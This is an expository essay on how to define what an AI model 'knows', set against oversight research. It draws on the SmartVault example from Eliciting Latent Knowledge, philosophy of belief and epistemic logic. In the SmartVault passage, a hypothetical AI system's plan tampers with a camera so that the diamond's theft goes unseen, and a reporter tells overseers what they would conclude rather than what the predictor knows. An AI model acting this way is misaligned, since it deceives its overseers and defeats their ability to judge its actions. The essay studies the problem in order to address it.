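# What a model knows: information it represents and information it could only compute

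## What it means to ask what a model knows

The question of what an AI model knows arises in research on AI oversight, the study of how people can judge the behaviour of systems that may be more capable than they are. A large model answers questions, forecasts events and writes code using billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and a person who inspects those numbers finds no list of facts. The model holds some information in a form it can use right away. Other information follows from what the model holds but would have to be computed, which could take anything from one easy step to more computing than anyone could afford. An overseer, the person or system that must judge a model's behaviour, possibly with help from other AI systems, may want the model to report everything it knows. How clear that demand is depends on how clearly we can distinguish what the model holds from what it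 could compute.

### The SmartVault

Much of the discussion goes back to an example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the devices, so an AI system works them. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes in the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and learns to forecast what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People judge which forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast this second model would rate highly.

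Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but for the many that aren't, the owner has only the forecast images to judge by. Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond gone and the camera altered to keep showing a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show, but its forecast is indistinguishable from the one for a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

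The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but insufficient, because a clever enough plan may defeat all of them, and because something has already gone wrong when people need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather ask the predictor. Intuitively, it has the answer, because when the camera no longer showed the real room, it could hardly have predicted the image correctly without somehow taking the tampering into account.

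*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds a reporter, which learns to answer questions about what the predictor knows by drawing on the predictor's internal computation. The natural way to train a reporter is on easy scenes, where people can be sure of the right answers. But two very different reporters would score perfectly on those scenes. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and would report the tampering. The other works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and would call the diamond safe.

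The answer "the diamond is safe" is a failure of reporting only if the predictor had information about the tampering and the reporter left it out. Without that information, the answer is a mistake that no reporter could have avoided. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that a model never give an answer that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. They admit that they have no formal definition of knowing. They offer informal criteria, based on whether the model's behaviour depends on the fact, and leave the final decision to human judgement. The lack of a definition did little harm to their work, because every training method they had considered already failed in cases where the model plainly knew. An overseer who asks for *everything* a model knows cannot postpone the disputed cases in this way.

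### Where a model can hold information

A few terms from machine learning help describe where the predictor's information about the tampering might be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as numbers that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly, using examples. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that weights usually stay fixed after deployment. It counts them as part of the model but excludes the prompt, which is the input a user supplies. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights while processing a particular input.

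*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) matches weights and activations to two ways of having a belief. Stored beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and currently active judgements would be in the activations. The SmartVault's predictor would need both. Its weights hold what it has learned about cameras and wiring in general. If it has never been given a particular plan before, the information that the plan will tamper with a particular camera can only be in its activations.

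A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next output. In a transformer, the network design behind most modern general-purpose models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that with L layers, information travels at most L steps within one pass. A single pass therefore cannot finish a calculation that needs more than L steps, each building on the one before.

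A model can get past the limit of a single pass by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each new piece of text goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so a model that writes T pieces gets T passes in a row, and with enough passes it can solve problems that no single pass can. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a working memory. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer has to go through it, because information has no other way to get from the later layers back to the earlier ones. An overseer who reads the text therefore sees some of the reasoning on hard problems. The paper warns that this record is incomplete, because other relevant reasoning may take place only in the activations.

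A model may be unable to give an answer immediately but able to give it after a page of reasoning. A description of how the model works doesn't determine whether it knew the answer before it wrote the page.

### The word "knows"

In questions like this, "knows" mostly means "holds correct information". Philosophers usually require more of knowledge, such as good grounds, but the owner of the diamond doesn't need that.

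Whether a model's information is correct depends on the standard of truth. Abram Demski, a researcher who has proposed a definition of knowledge for this problem, remarks in *ELK Thought Dump* that all anyone knows of the predictor is that it predicts its observations well. The obvious standard for a learner of that kind is a correct forecast, and an accurate forecast of what the doctored camera will show meets that standard. But the owner is asking about the diamond, so what matters is the model's information about the room, which training never checked directly.

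Using the word "know" doesn't imply that the model is conscious either. Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Eric Schwitzgebel's view that an artificial system would need experiences before it definitely counted as a believer, as well as rival theories, some of which imply that a range of artificial systems could have beliefs. Chalmers suggests avoiding this dispute by speaking of a broader class of states that do not require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, whether or not it has experiences. The predictor may hold information about the tampering in the same sense.

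### Seven cases

People's judgements about knowledge agree on some examples and split on others. Seven of them cover most of the ground.

1. Stored fact. A model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and gives that answer when someone asks.
2. Unjoined pair. A model stores the fact that Anna works in the Lyon office and, separately, the fact that the Lyon office will close in May. It has never drawn the conclusion that Anna's office will close in May.
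3. Factoring. A model holds a very large number and a method for finding its factors. Only a long computation would reveal them, and the model has not carried it out.
4. Encrypted book. A model holds the complete text of a book in encrypted form and cannot read it.
5. Dominoes. A model holds the exact layout of a great many dominoes and the rules by which one knocks over the next. It has not worked out how they will fall.
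6. Chess rule. A chess program's play fits the rule "get the queen out early", though the rule is written nowhere in the program.
7. Tampered camera. The SmartVault's predictor makes a correct forecast that depends on the tampering, and the reporter never mentions it.

In people, the signs of knowledge tend to occur together. Someone who knows the capital of France has the fact in memory, can state it on request, relies on it when booking a train, and does all this without effort. The same is largely true of the model in the stored-fact case. In the tampered-camera case, the model shows every sign except stating what it knows, and Christiano and colleagues treat it as a plain example of a model that knows. In the five cases in between, the signs are mixed, so people who care about different signs disagree in good faith about whether the model knows.

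A model might store two facts that together imply the closure of Anna's office, without having taken the short step of combining them. A manager who had both facts and told Anna nothing would get little sympathy for saying they didn't know about the closure. But people often overlook such conclusions, and until the model combines the facts, its behavior need not reflect the closure.

Factoring a number can take a longer computation. A number determines its factors, so a model given the number needs only to compute them. A model might factor 391 (17 times 23) in a single forward pass, but a longer number might take pages of written reasoning, and one that cryptographers chose for its difficulty may take more computing power than anyone has. Anyone who says that a model knows the factors in the easy cases but not in the hard ones has to say where the knowledge stops, and no particular length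 seems like a natural cutoff.

The encrypted book is partly similar, since an enormous search might in principle recover the text. But a short key would decrypt the whole book at once. Someone who thinks of knowledge as possession will point out that the key adds only a line of characters to the hundreds of pages the model already has. Someone who thinks of it as ability will say the model does not know the plot, because it cannot answer any question about it.

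No key is needed to predict how the dominoes will fall, and anyone patient could trace the fall piece by piece. The disagreement has more to do with why someone is asking what the model knows. A model that chose the layout may bring about a result it never worked out. Someone worried about negligence will say that the model could have worked the result out, while someone worried about deception may answer that it had nothing to conceal because it hadn't yet done so.

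The chess rule raises a different problem, because it describes what the program already does rather than a conclusion it has yet to compute. An opponent who uses the rule will predict the program's moves better. Some people would take that as enough to credit the program with the rule, while others would call it only a regularity in the program's play. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about language models. Researchers had found an internal feature in one model that was active when the model flattered its user, and had labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that a system, like a person, can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. The difficulty also arises outside chess. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor, for simplicity, as reasoning with one tidy model of the world, but they expect that a real one might rely on simple heuristics and correlations, with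 different methods for different situations.

### Two extreme answers

We could say that a model knows a fact only if some internal state represents it explicitly, ready for use. This definition is easy to apply in the simplest case that Christiano and colleagues mention, where a single neuron represents whether there is a diamond in the room and an overseer need only look at that neuron. It is harder to apply in other cases, because a network contains numbers rather than sentences, and it soon becomes unclear what counts as explicit. Christiano and colleagues think the hard cases are those where a familiar human idea corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. A strict reader could then deny that the predictor explicitly represents anything about tampering, and the owner would get no warning.

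The opposite answer counts everything that the model could compute from what it holds. No reporter could deliver all of this, because the list has no end, although an overseer who received it would have no omissions to fear. Chalmers, who wants researchers to build systems that log a model's beliefs and goals over time, notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a full log is impossible. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. And if "could" means "given unlimited time", a model that holds the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that no one will ever prove.

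Both answers also depend on how much computation is allowed. "Could compute" needs a limit because one forward pass, a page of written reasoning and a year on a large computer give three different lists of facts for the same weights. "Written down" needs one too, because somebody has to decode the internal state, and a reader who does enough decoding is working the fact out afresh. Christiano and colleagues describe the worst case as one where the translation into human terms is more complex than the predictor itself. They observe that a reporter, the model that does the translating, can easily make up the structure the overseer was hoping to find if it is that complex.

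## Active, stored and merely possible beliefs

Philosophers of mind faced a similar choice about people before it arose for neural networks. A person believes many things, thinks about few of them at any moment, and could quickly come to believe many more. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between beliefs a person already has and beliefs they could merely form.

### Occurrent and dispositional belief

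*Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions, from occurrences. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" describes a disposition and can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" describes an occurrence and cannot. Beliefs can take either form. Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, has an occurrent (active) belief while the thought is in his mind. The rest of the time he has the same belief dispositionally.

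Many philosophers explain this through representationalism, the view that believing something requires an internal representation of it that plays the right part in thought and action. On this view, a representation of Harry's opinion is stored in his memory, and the belief becomes occurrent when he retrieves it.

It is less clear what makes a belief active. A common answer is that it must be conscious. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, describe an occurrent belief as a thought that someone consciously endorses. But beliefs can also guide what people do without their noticing. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, imagines Katy, who knocks a glass from a cupboard and catches it without thinking because she believes it is precious. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects the definition by consciousness and also the view that any manifestation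 of a disposition is an occurrent state. Bartlett proposes instead that occurrent states are simply active states. This definition suits AI better because it leaves aside the question of consciousness.

A dispositional belief can fail to show even when someone asks about it. In an example that Rose and Schaffer discuss, Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for an exam. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she can only guess. In an earlier survey that used five cases of this kind, most respondents said the person knew the answer, but only a minority said the person believed it. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense of belief, the result reversed.

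Surveys like these show how people use a word, which may not settle much about minds or models. Rose and Schaffer's explanation of Kate's case is more useful. A glass inside careful packaging doesn't break when someone hits it, but it is still fragile. In the same way, Kate's panic masks a belief she still has. A model that fails to answer one question may still hold the answer.

### Having a belief and being ready to form one

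We can also credit someone with a belief too early. The philosopher William Lycan (1986) writes that his wife Mary has just told him his tie looks like a fairground prize. He supposes she also believes that she is less than eighteen feet tall and that snow in Stockholm does not turn bright orange when it lands, though she may never have considered either. Lycan calls such beliefs tacit.

Robert Audi argued against attributing beliefs so freely in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). If someone asked Mary whether she was under eighteen feet tall, she would say yes without having to think. Audi holds that before the question she had only a disposition to believe this. A question activates a dispositional belief that someone already has, whereas someone with only a disposition to believe forms a new belief when asked. Mary would give the same answer in either case. Audi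 grants that the explanation that comes to mind first is that she believed it all along, but he denies that it is the best one, because people can also form new beliefs very quickly.

The difference is easiest to see when the new belief depends on perception. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a train passenger who has woken from a nap but has not yet opened his eyes. Opening them would give him many beliefs about the landscape, but nobody would say he already has those beliefs. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, notes that philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions leave out dispositions that require new information from the senses. That rule excludes the passenger's case but not Mary's, because she can answer from what she already knows about her height.

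Paterson, who sides with Audi, considers the objection that if a belief is a disposition, and Mary is disposed to say that she is under eighteen feet tall, then she already has the belief. Paterson replies that something can be disposed to acquire a disposition. Glasses that darken in sunlight are disposed, while still clear, to become disposed to reflect light differently, but they don't have this second disposition until the sun reaches them. Mary is likewise disposed to form the belief. However, anyone can see whether the glasses have darkened, while Mary would give the same answer before and after the supposed change, so evidence for the change would have to come from something other than her answer.

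Rose and Schaffer count much more as belief. For them, a dispositional belief is information available to the mind, and an ordinary adult has such beliefs about many truths of arithmetic that she has never considered. They accept that a person may have infinitely many. Paterson finds this suspicious because Mary would have a separate belief that she is not over *n* feet tall for every number *n* above eighteen. But infinity alone is a weak objection. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display without storing any of the sums, and if beliefs are dispositions, a finite mind can have any number of them. This still leaves Audi's question of whether "available" covers only what a person can retrieve or also what the person would have to work out.

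### Zebras without overcoats

Daniel Dennett's best-known example of the problem is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Almost everyone who hears this agrees at once and seems to have believed it already, though hardly anyone had thought about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, people who know that there are eight planets also seem to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody could store all of these beliefs separately, so a representationalist has to explain how people can believe something they have not stored.

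One way is to store beliefs in a different form, such as a map. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets represents all at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Moving a mountain further north on a map also changes its distance from everything else without further work. But maps represent too much. A flat map with a triangle on it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, and a person who knows no geometry could hold the map in mind without believing that.

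Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman kept the idea that beliefs are stored in a form like sentences, but also counted the obvious consequences of stored beliefs as beliefs. On this account, someone who stores the number of planets also believes there are fewer than nine, because that follows so easily. The account is less clear about the belief that wild zebras don't wear clothes. Perhaps people store the more general belief that wild animals don't wear clothes, but that is about as unlikely to have crossed their minds.

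The main objection is that "obvious" has no fixed limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be a sharp line between what a person has stored and what they have not, but there is none between what they believe tacitly and what they could derive but do not believe, because the speed of a derivation is a matter of degree. Most adults can multiply 6 by 7 at once, while many need half a minute to multiply 17 by 23. Someone who practises mental arithmetic may do both at once.

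Counting the steps of inference does not fix the account. If the obvious consequences of a person's beliefs are also beliefs, then so are the obvious consequences of those consequences. A long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps, so the person would believe the theorem before seeing the proof. If instead only the first step from a stored belief counts, then what someone believes depends on exactly which sentences their memory contains, which nobody knows.

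*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) describes how David Kirsh tried to set a firmer limit than "obvious". For Kirsh, information is explicit only if a system can get at it in constant time, that is, in time that does not increase with the size of the task. This limit would be loose for a transformer, though, because anything the model could produce in the fixed number of steps of one forward pass might count as explicit, even the factors of 391.

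Lycan's tacit beliefs face the same difficulty. Paterson points out that his example, Mary's belief that she is under eighteen feet tall, can be read in two ways. Mary may have formed the belief when she once considered her height, in which case it is an ordinary stored belief. Or she may count as having it only because it follows obviously from her knowing that she is under six feet tall and that six is less than eighteen, in which case the account again needs a limit on which consequences count as beliefs.

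Mark Crimmins (1992) proposed that a person tacitly believes something if it is *as if* they believed it explicitly, a test that doesn't require measuring derivations. Consider a colleague who knows that Anna works in the Lyon office and that the office will close in May. When someone asks him whether Anna's office is closing, he immediately says yes, as if he had stored the conclusion. But a week earlier, when nobody had asked, he ordered her a new desk for delivery to Lyon in June. The order doesn't fit the belief, so whether he tacitly held it depends on which situations count. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that representationalism risks collapsing into its rival if a belief-like pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, whatever representations lie beneath it.

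Philosophers also disagree about whether an unstored belief can explain anything. Chandler reports that Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, was willing to attribute such beliefs to people but denied that they explain behaviour. In Dennett's counterexample, four men have different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square, but the same conclusion follows from what each of them knows. Attributing that conclusion to all four lets us predict that they will give the same answer to a question about it. Chandler replies that they do so only because each man can derive the conclusion when asked. That seems right, and it matters in the case of the desk order. The colleague's readiness to infer that Anna's office would close explains his later answer, but it did not influence what he did before he drew the inference.

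### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The rival view, dispositionalism, holds that to have a belief is to be prone to act and think in certain ways, with no stored item required. In Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is prone to skate warily, warn other skaters, object when anyone says the ice is safe, and dwell on possible disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

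Earlier dispositionalists considered only outward behaviour, which does not always reveal what a person believes. A person who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and expect the umbrella to help. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to say nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* therefore adds dispositions to think and feel. The Muscovite condemns the purges in private thought, which counts towards believing that they were wrong.

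Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. People can fit the profile of an extravert closely, slightly or somewhere in between, and he thinks they can fit the profile of a belief to different degrees as well. His examples include these:

- Someone slowly loses, over a lifetime, the ability to recall another person's name.
- A mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana, but grows suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and would tell her therapist that she is worried.
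- Someone sincerely asserts that two groups of people are equal and reaffirms it whenever the question comes up, while much of their spontaneous behaviour suggests otherwise.
- Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work will be closed, and later sets off towards the bridge as usual.

In each case, Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. This differs from being unsure, because the person who asserts equality may feel entirely certain. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes such people, who sincerely endorse a view but generally don't act in accordance with it.

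Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. In the bridge case, a representationalist can simply say that Ben stored the message but failed to retrieve it in time, which explains his mistake at least as well as half belief does. The mother's case is harder to explain this way, since she seems to have both her worry and her denial available on the same evening. A representationalist could say that she has two conflicting beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a theory on which people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, so that changing a belief in one need not affect a related belief in another. Such a theory could also explain how someone can know where Anna works and which office is closing without connecting the two facts.

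Schwitzgebel accepts in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that evidence about what is inside the head could in principle decide between these descriptions. He considers it premature to tie belief to any particular architecture, but would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the specific structure a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school. Researchers can inspect every number in a neural network, so such a discovery might come sooner for a model than for a brain. They would still have to agree on which patterns of numbers count as representations, and Schwitzgebel doubts there is much agreement even about the patterns of activity that cognitive scientists already study.

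Half belief may be common in language models. Chalmers notes that on many questions a model's verdict changes with the wording of the prompt. Such a model seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief. Chalmers suggests treating it like the people in Schwitzgebel's examples. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer, however, plausibly has a false belief.

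### Are activations occurrent and weights dispositional?

Chalmers proposes, in passing and as a rough guide, that a model's occurrent beliefs are in its activations and its dispositional beliefs are in its weights. This would give an overseer two definite places to look. The mapping works well for the stored fact about Paris, but it misleads in other cases.

One problem with activations is that they can carry information nothing uses. Chalmers explains that most theories of what an internal state represents rely on information, on use, or on both. In theories based on information, what a state represents depends on what causes it. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge appears at a certain angle, so they represent edges at that angle. In theories based on use, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying a pattern of activations makes a model start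 talking about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor receives an image of the room. Its early activations may carry almost everything in the image, including the number of floor tiles, and an engineer could train a separate program to read that number from them. But if no later layer uses the number, there is little reason to say that the predictor has a belief about it.

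Researchers can test whether a network uses information by changing its activations and seeing whether its behavior changes. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. They trained probes, small programs that read a network's activations, to tell which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The probes had shown that the activations contained information about the board, and the intervention gave much stronger reason to think that the network was using it.

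Whether an unused pattern counts as occurrent depends on what "active" means. A state might be active because something is going on inside it, or because it is affecting other states or the system's output. The tile pattern is active in the first sense, as any activation is, but not in the second. The second sense is the one that matters in Katy's case, since her belief that the glass was precious led her to catch it, whether or not she was aware of the belief.

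Even an activation the model uses may represent something other than a belief. Chalmers points out that the same proposition can be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition, and that confusing them could be disastrous. For example, people might suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead. The predictor does something similar when it forecasts the result of a plan the system has not carried out. An activation that represents the diamond as missing might then mean only that the diamond *would* be missing if the system chose that plan.

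Activations can also hold stored beliefs, which the translation assigns to weights. Suppose a user mentions early in a long conversation that the Lyon office will close in May, and then asks for help with a recipe. The weights do not change, but the news stays in the conversation and in the activations the model computed from it, available if the user returns to the subject. In a person, we would call this a dispositional belief.

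The opposite difficulty is that the weights may hold only a readiness to form beliefs. Frise argues that human memory also holds only this readiness. Psychologists have found that memory extracts the gist of what enters it, rather than keeping a copy, combines the gist with what is already there, and rebuilds the content at recall, partly from the cue. A leading question can add details to what a witness remembers, and people who study a list of related words often wrongly recall that the list included the word for its theme. Frise concludes that if believing requires a stored representation with the right content, people have no stored beliefs, and memory gives them only dispositions to believe.

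A second argument in Frise is that what people store does not determine whether they believe it. Someone who has merely imagined beer in the fridge may store much the same representation as someone who has seen it there. Whether they open the fridge depends on whether they take the image for a memory or a fantasy when they recall it.

Both arguments concern people, and the first only partly applies to models. Recalling a fact rewrites a person's memory of it but doesn't change a deployed model's weights. Frise also allows that some well-memorised facts may survive in people unchanged. Weights still resemble the memory that Frise describes in one important way, because they contain no sentence about Paris and the model has to compute its answer from the prompt. Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which Chandler quotes, requires a structured object in the right place in the system,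 an interpretation for it, and a mechanism that reads it. Chandler notes that many people want to keep connection weights out of that category because the system itself seems unable to reason with whatever information they contain. Chalmers reports an experiment that complicates this view. In it, researchers changed one model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave travel advice to match, but the change seemed to work in only one direction, since a prompt asking for a tower in Rome did not bring up the Eiffel Tower.

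A dispositionalist would object to translating occurrent and stored beliefs into activations and weights. Schwitzgebel suggests that there is no such thing as occurrent belief, since a belief is a pattern of dispositions, and a passing judgement may express that pattern but cannot be it. On that view, activations are never beliefs. Strictly speaking, weights aren't either, because the dispositions belong to the whole system, including the program that runs the model and the text it has been given.

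These difficulties matter most for the unjoined pair, the facts about Anna's workplace and the closure of the Lyon office. The model's weights hold both facts and whatever would enable the model to combine them. If everything the weights make possible is a dispositional belief, the model already believes that Anna's office will close, and Audi's distinction disappears. Keeping the distinction requires showing that the model can retrieve "Paris" but would have to work out that the office will close. But both answers take computation, so the difference between retrieving and working out may be a matter of degree.

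## Facts that follow from what a model already holds

The problem of derivable facts is extreme in logic, where the standard definition of knowledge implies that an agent knows every fact that follows from what it knows. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) traces the formal study of knowledge to the early 1950s and names Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as its first book-length treatment. For Hintikka, a person knows whatever is true in every possibility that their information leaves open. Someone who has heard only that Anna works in either Lyon or Paris can't tell which, but knows that she works in France, because that is true in both cases.

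### Logical omniscience

In this tradition, a possible world is a complete way things could be. Under the definition Halpern and Pucella (2007) give in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

Suppose an agent knows p and also knows that if p, then q. Take any world the agent considers possible. Both p and "if p, then q" are true there, and possible worlds obey logic, so q is true there as well. The same goes for every other world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows q. With K for "the agent knows that", this is

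(Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → Kq.

Logicians call this property closure under consequence. We can apply it again to q and whatever follows from q, so a conclusion a million steps away counts as known just as much as one a single step away. An agent who knows nothing else still knows every theorem of logic, because theorems are true in every possible world. Together, these two results are known as the problem of logical omniscience.

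On this definition, the model that stores the facts that Anna works in the Lyon office and that the Lyon office will close already knows that Anna's office will close. It also knows the factors of any number it can write down, because a number has the same factors in every possible world.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and had run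 the proof through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check, which found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Those axioms were already known, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement the year before. Earlier language models could state both. The hypothesis is true in every world where the axioms are true, so under the definition, any earlier model that knew the axioms already knew the hypothesis. So did every mathematician who had accepted the axioms and failed to find a proof. Before November 2026, anyone who applied the definition would have had to say that these models knew *whether* the hypothesis was true, without being able to say which answer they knew. An overseer who demanded a report of everything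 a model knew would have had to fault a 2025 model for omitting the answer.

Logicians kept the definition anyway, because it is useful for describing what information a system carries. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) gives an example from computer networks. Machine A keeps sending a message to machine B until B acknowledges it. Meanwhile, A receives something from a third machine, C, that C could not have sent unless B already had A's message. A's internal state now carries the information that B has the message, so A knows this by Hintikka's definition. In practice, A will usually keep sending until the acknowledgement comes, because nobody programmed it to draw the inference. Halpern and colleagues call this broad notion implicit knowledge. An engineer can use it to describe the system even if A cannot compute it. They think we need a narrower notion, explicit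 knowledge, for what an agent can act on.

### Explicit belief and awareness

Hector Levesque drew a similar distinction in 1984, in a logic with separate operators for implicit and explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. These can be partial, leaving some questions open, or incoherent, making a sentence and its negation both true. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with its beliefs.

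Because a partial situation can leave a theorem open, the model need not explicitly believe every theorem. Incoherent situations block inferences. Suppose the model stores the beliefs that Anna works in Lyon and that if she works in Lyon, her office will close. The second belief amounts to "either Anna does not work in Lyon, or her office will close". Both beliefs are true in an incoherent situation where Anna both works in Lyon and doesn't, even if that situation leaves open whether her office will close. The model therefore believes the two facts explicitly, but believes only implicitly that the office will close.

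Halpern and colleagues point out that, for sentences in a certain standard form, a program can quickly check whether one explicit belief guarantees another. The check misses some valid inferences but never counts an invalid one as valid.

However, Levesque's logic does not distinguish easy inferences from hard ones. A model that holds the number 391 and the rules of multiplication, but has not stored the factors, does not explicitly believe that 17 is a factor, because incoherent situations block the inferences needed to reach it. The same is true for the factors of a number with hundreds of digits, even though factoring 391 takes a moment and factoring the larger number may be impossible for anyone in practice. The logic also keeps some unwanted consequences. Any situation in which p is true is one in which "p or q" is true, so a model that explicitly believes p still has the endless list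 of such beliefs that Chalmers worried about.

Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, kept the possible worlds and added a second condition. Each agent has a set of sentences that it is aware of, and it explicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is in that set and is also true in every world the agent considers possible. With X for explicit knowledge and A for awareness,

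Xp ↔ (Kp ∧ Ap).

The most natural use of this is to model missing concepts. Halpern and Pucella mention someone weighing the possible outcomes of a war who cannot contemplate some of them. We can model such a person as aware of exactly those sentences whose basic terms they understand. This is the usual approach in economics, but it doesn't help with factoring, because a model that has the concepts of number and multiplication is aware of every sentence about the factors of a given number. The true ones hold in all possible worlds, so the model counts as knowing them. For the same reason, a model that understood the terms would count as knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

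To get a better answer, we would have to remove the sentences that name the factors from the awareness set ourselves. The definition allows this, since the set can contain any sentences. Halpern and Pucella think the result still misdescribes ignorance. In their example, Alice has not worked out whether a number n is prime, and in fact it is. The awareness approach gives her a single world, in which n is prime, and leaves "n is prime" out of her set. She therefore doesn't know that n is prime, but only because the sentence is missing from her set. Ordinarily, the reason would be that she thinks n might be composite.

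Halpern and Pucella prefer to let Alice consider two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is composite, even though one of them is impossible. A simple test screens out obviously impossible worlds. It might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. As Alice thinks for longer, a stronger test removes more worlds. Impossible worlds also let her give n a one-in-three chance of being prime. The awareness approach can't represent that estimate as hers, because it changes which sentences she knows but not the probabilities. Representing such estimates matters for language models, which can often give a sensible probability for a mathematical claim they have not worked out.

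### Knowing what one can compute

In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and colleagues divide an agent's internal state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data, and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". If the output is "Yes", the agent has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence. "No" means that the agent doesn't know the sentence to be true, and "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows.

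The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because the existence of a program that gives the right answer isn't enough for the agent to know that answer. For any question about what an agent knows, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" is right. Being able to run both doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one to trust.

So far nothing prevents the algorithm from outputting "Yes" for a falsehood, so Halpern and colleagues describe the basic notion as closer to belief. They call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers always agree with the agent's implicit knowledge. Even a program that always outputs "?" is sound. They connect expertise with giving a definite answer more often. For example, two blackjack players may see the same cards, but only the better one can work out whether to draw another. The sentences to which a sound algorithm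 answers "Yes" or "No" also form a principled awareness set.

The results for factoring largely match common sense. Suppose a model's algorithm tries each whole number from 2 to 1,000 as a divisor and then stops. Given 391, it finds 17 and outputs "Yes" to the sentence "this number has a factor between 1 and itself". Given a number hundreds of digits long with no small factors, it outputs "?". Trying divisors one by one soon becomes impractical because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, the number of divisions needed grows with the size of the number rather than its length. A number that takes 60 binary digits to write is larger than the age of the universe in seconds. When the entry was written, nobody knew the factors of certain numbers of around 400 digits, and the best methods and computers available were unlikely to find them.

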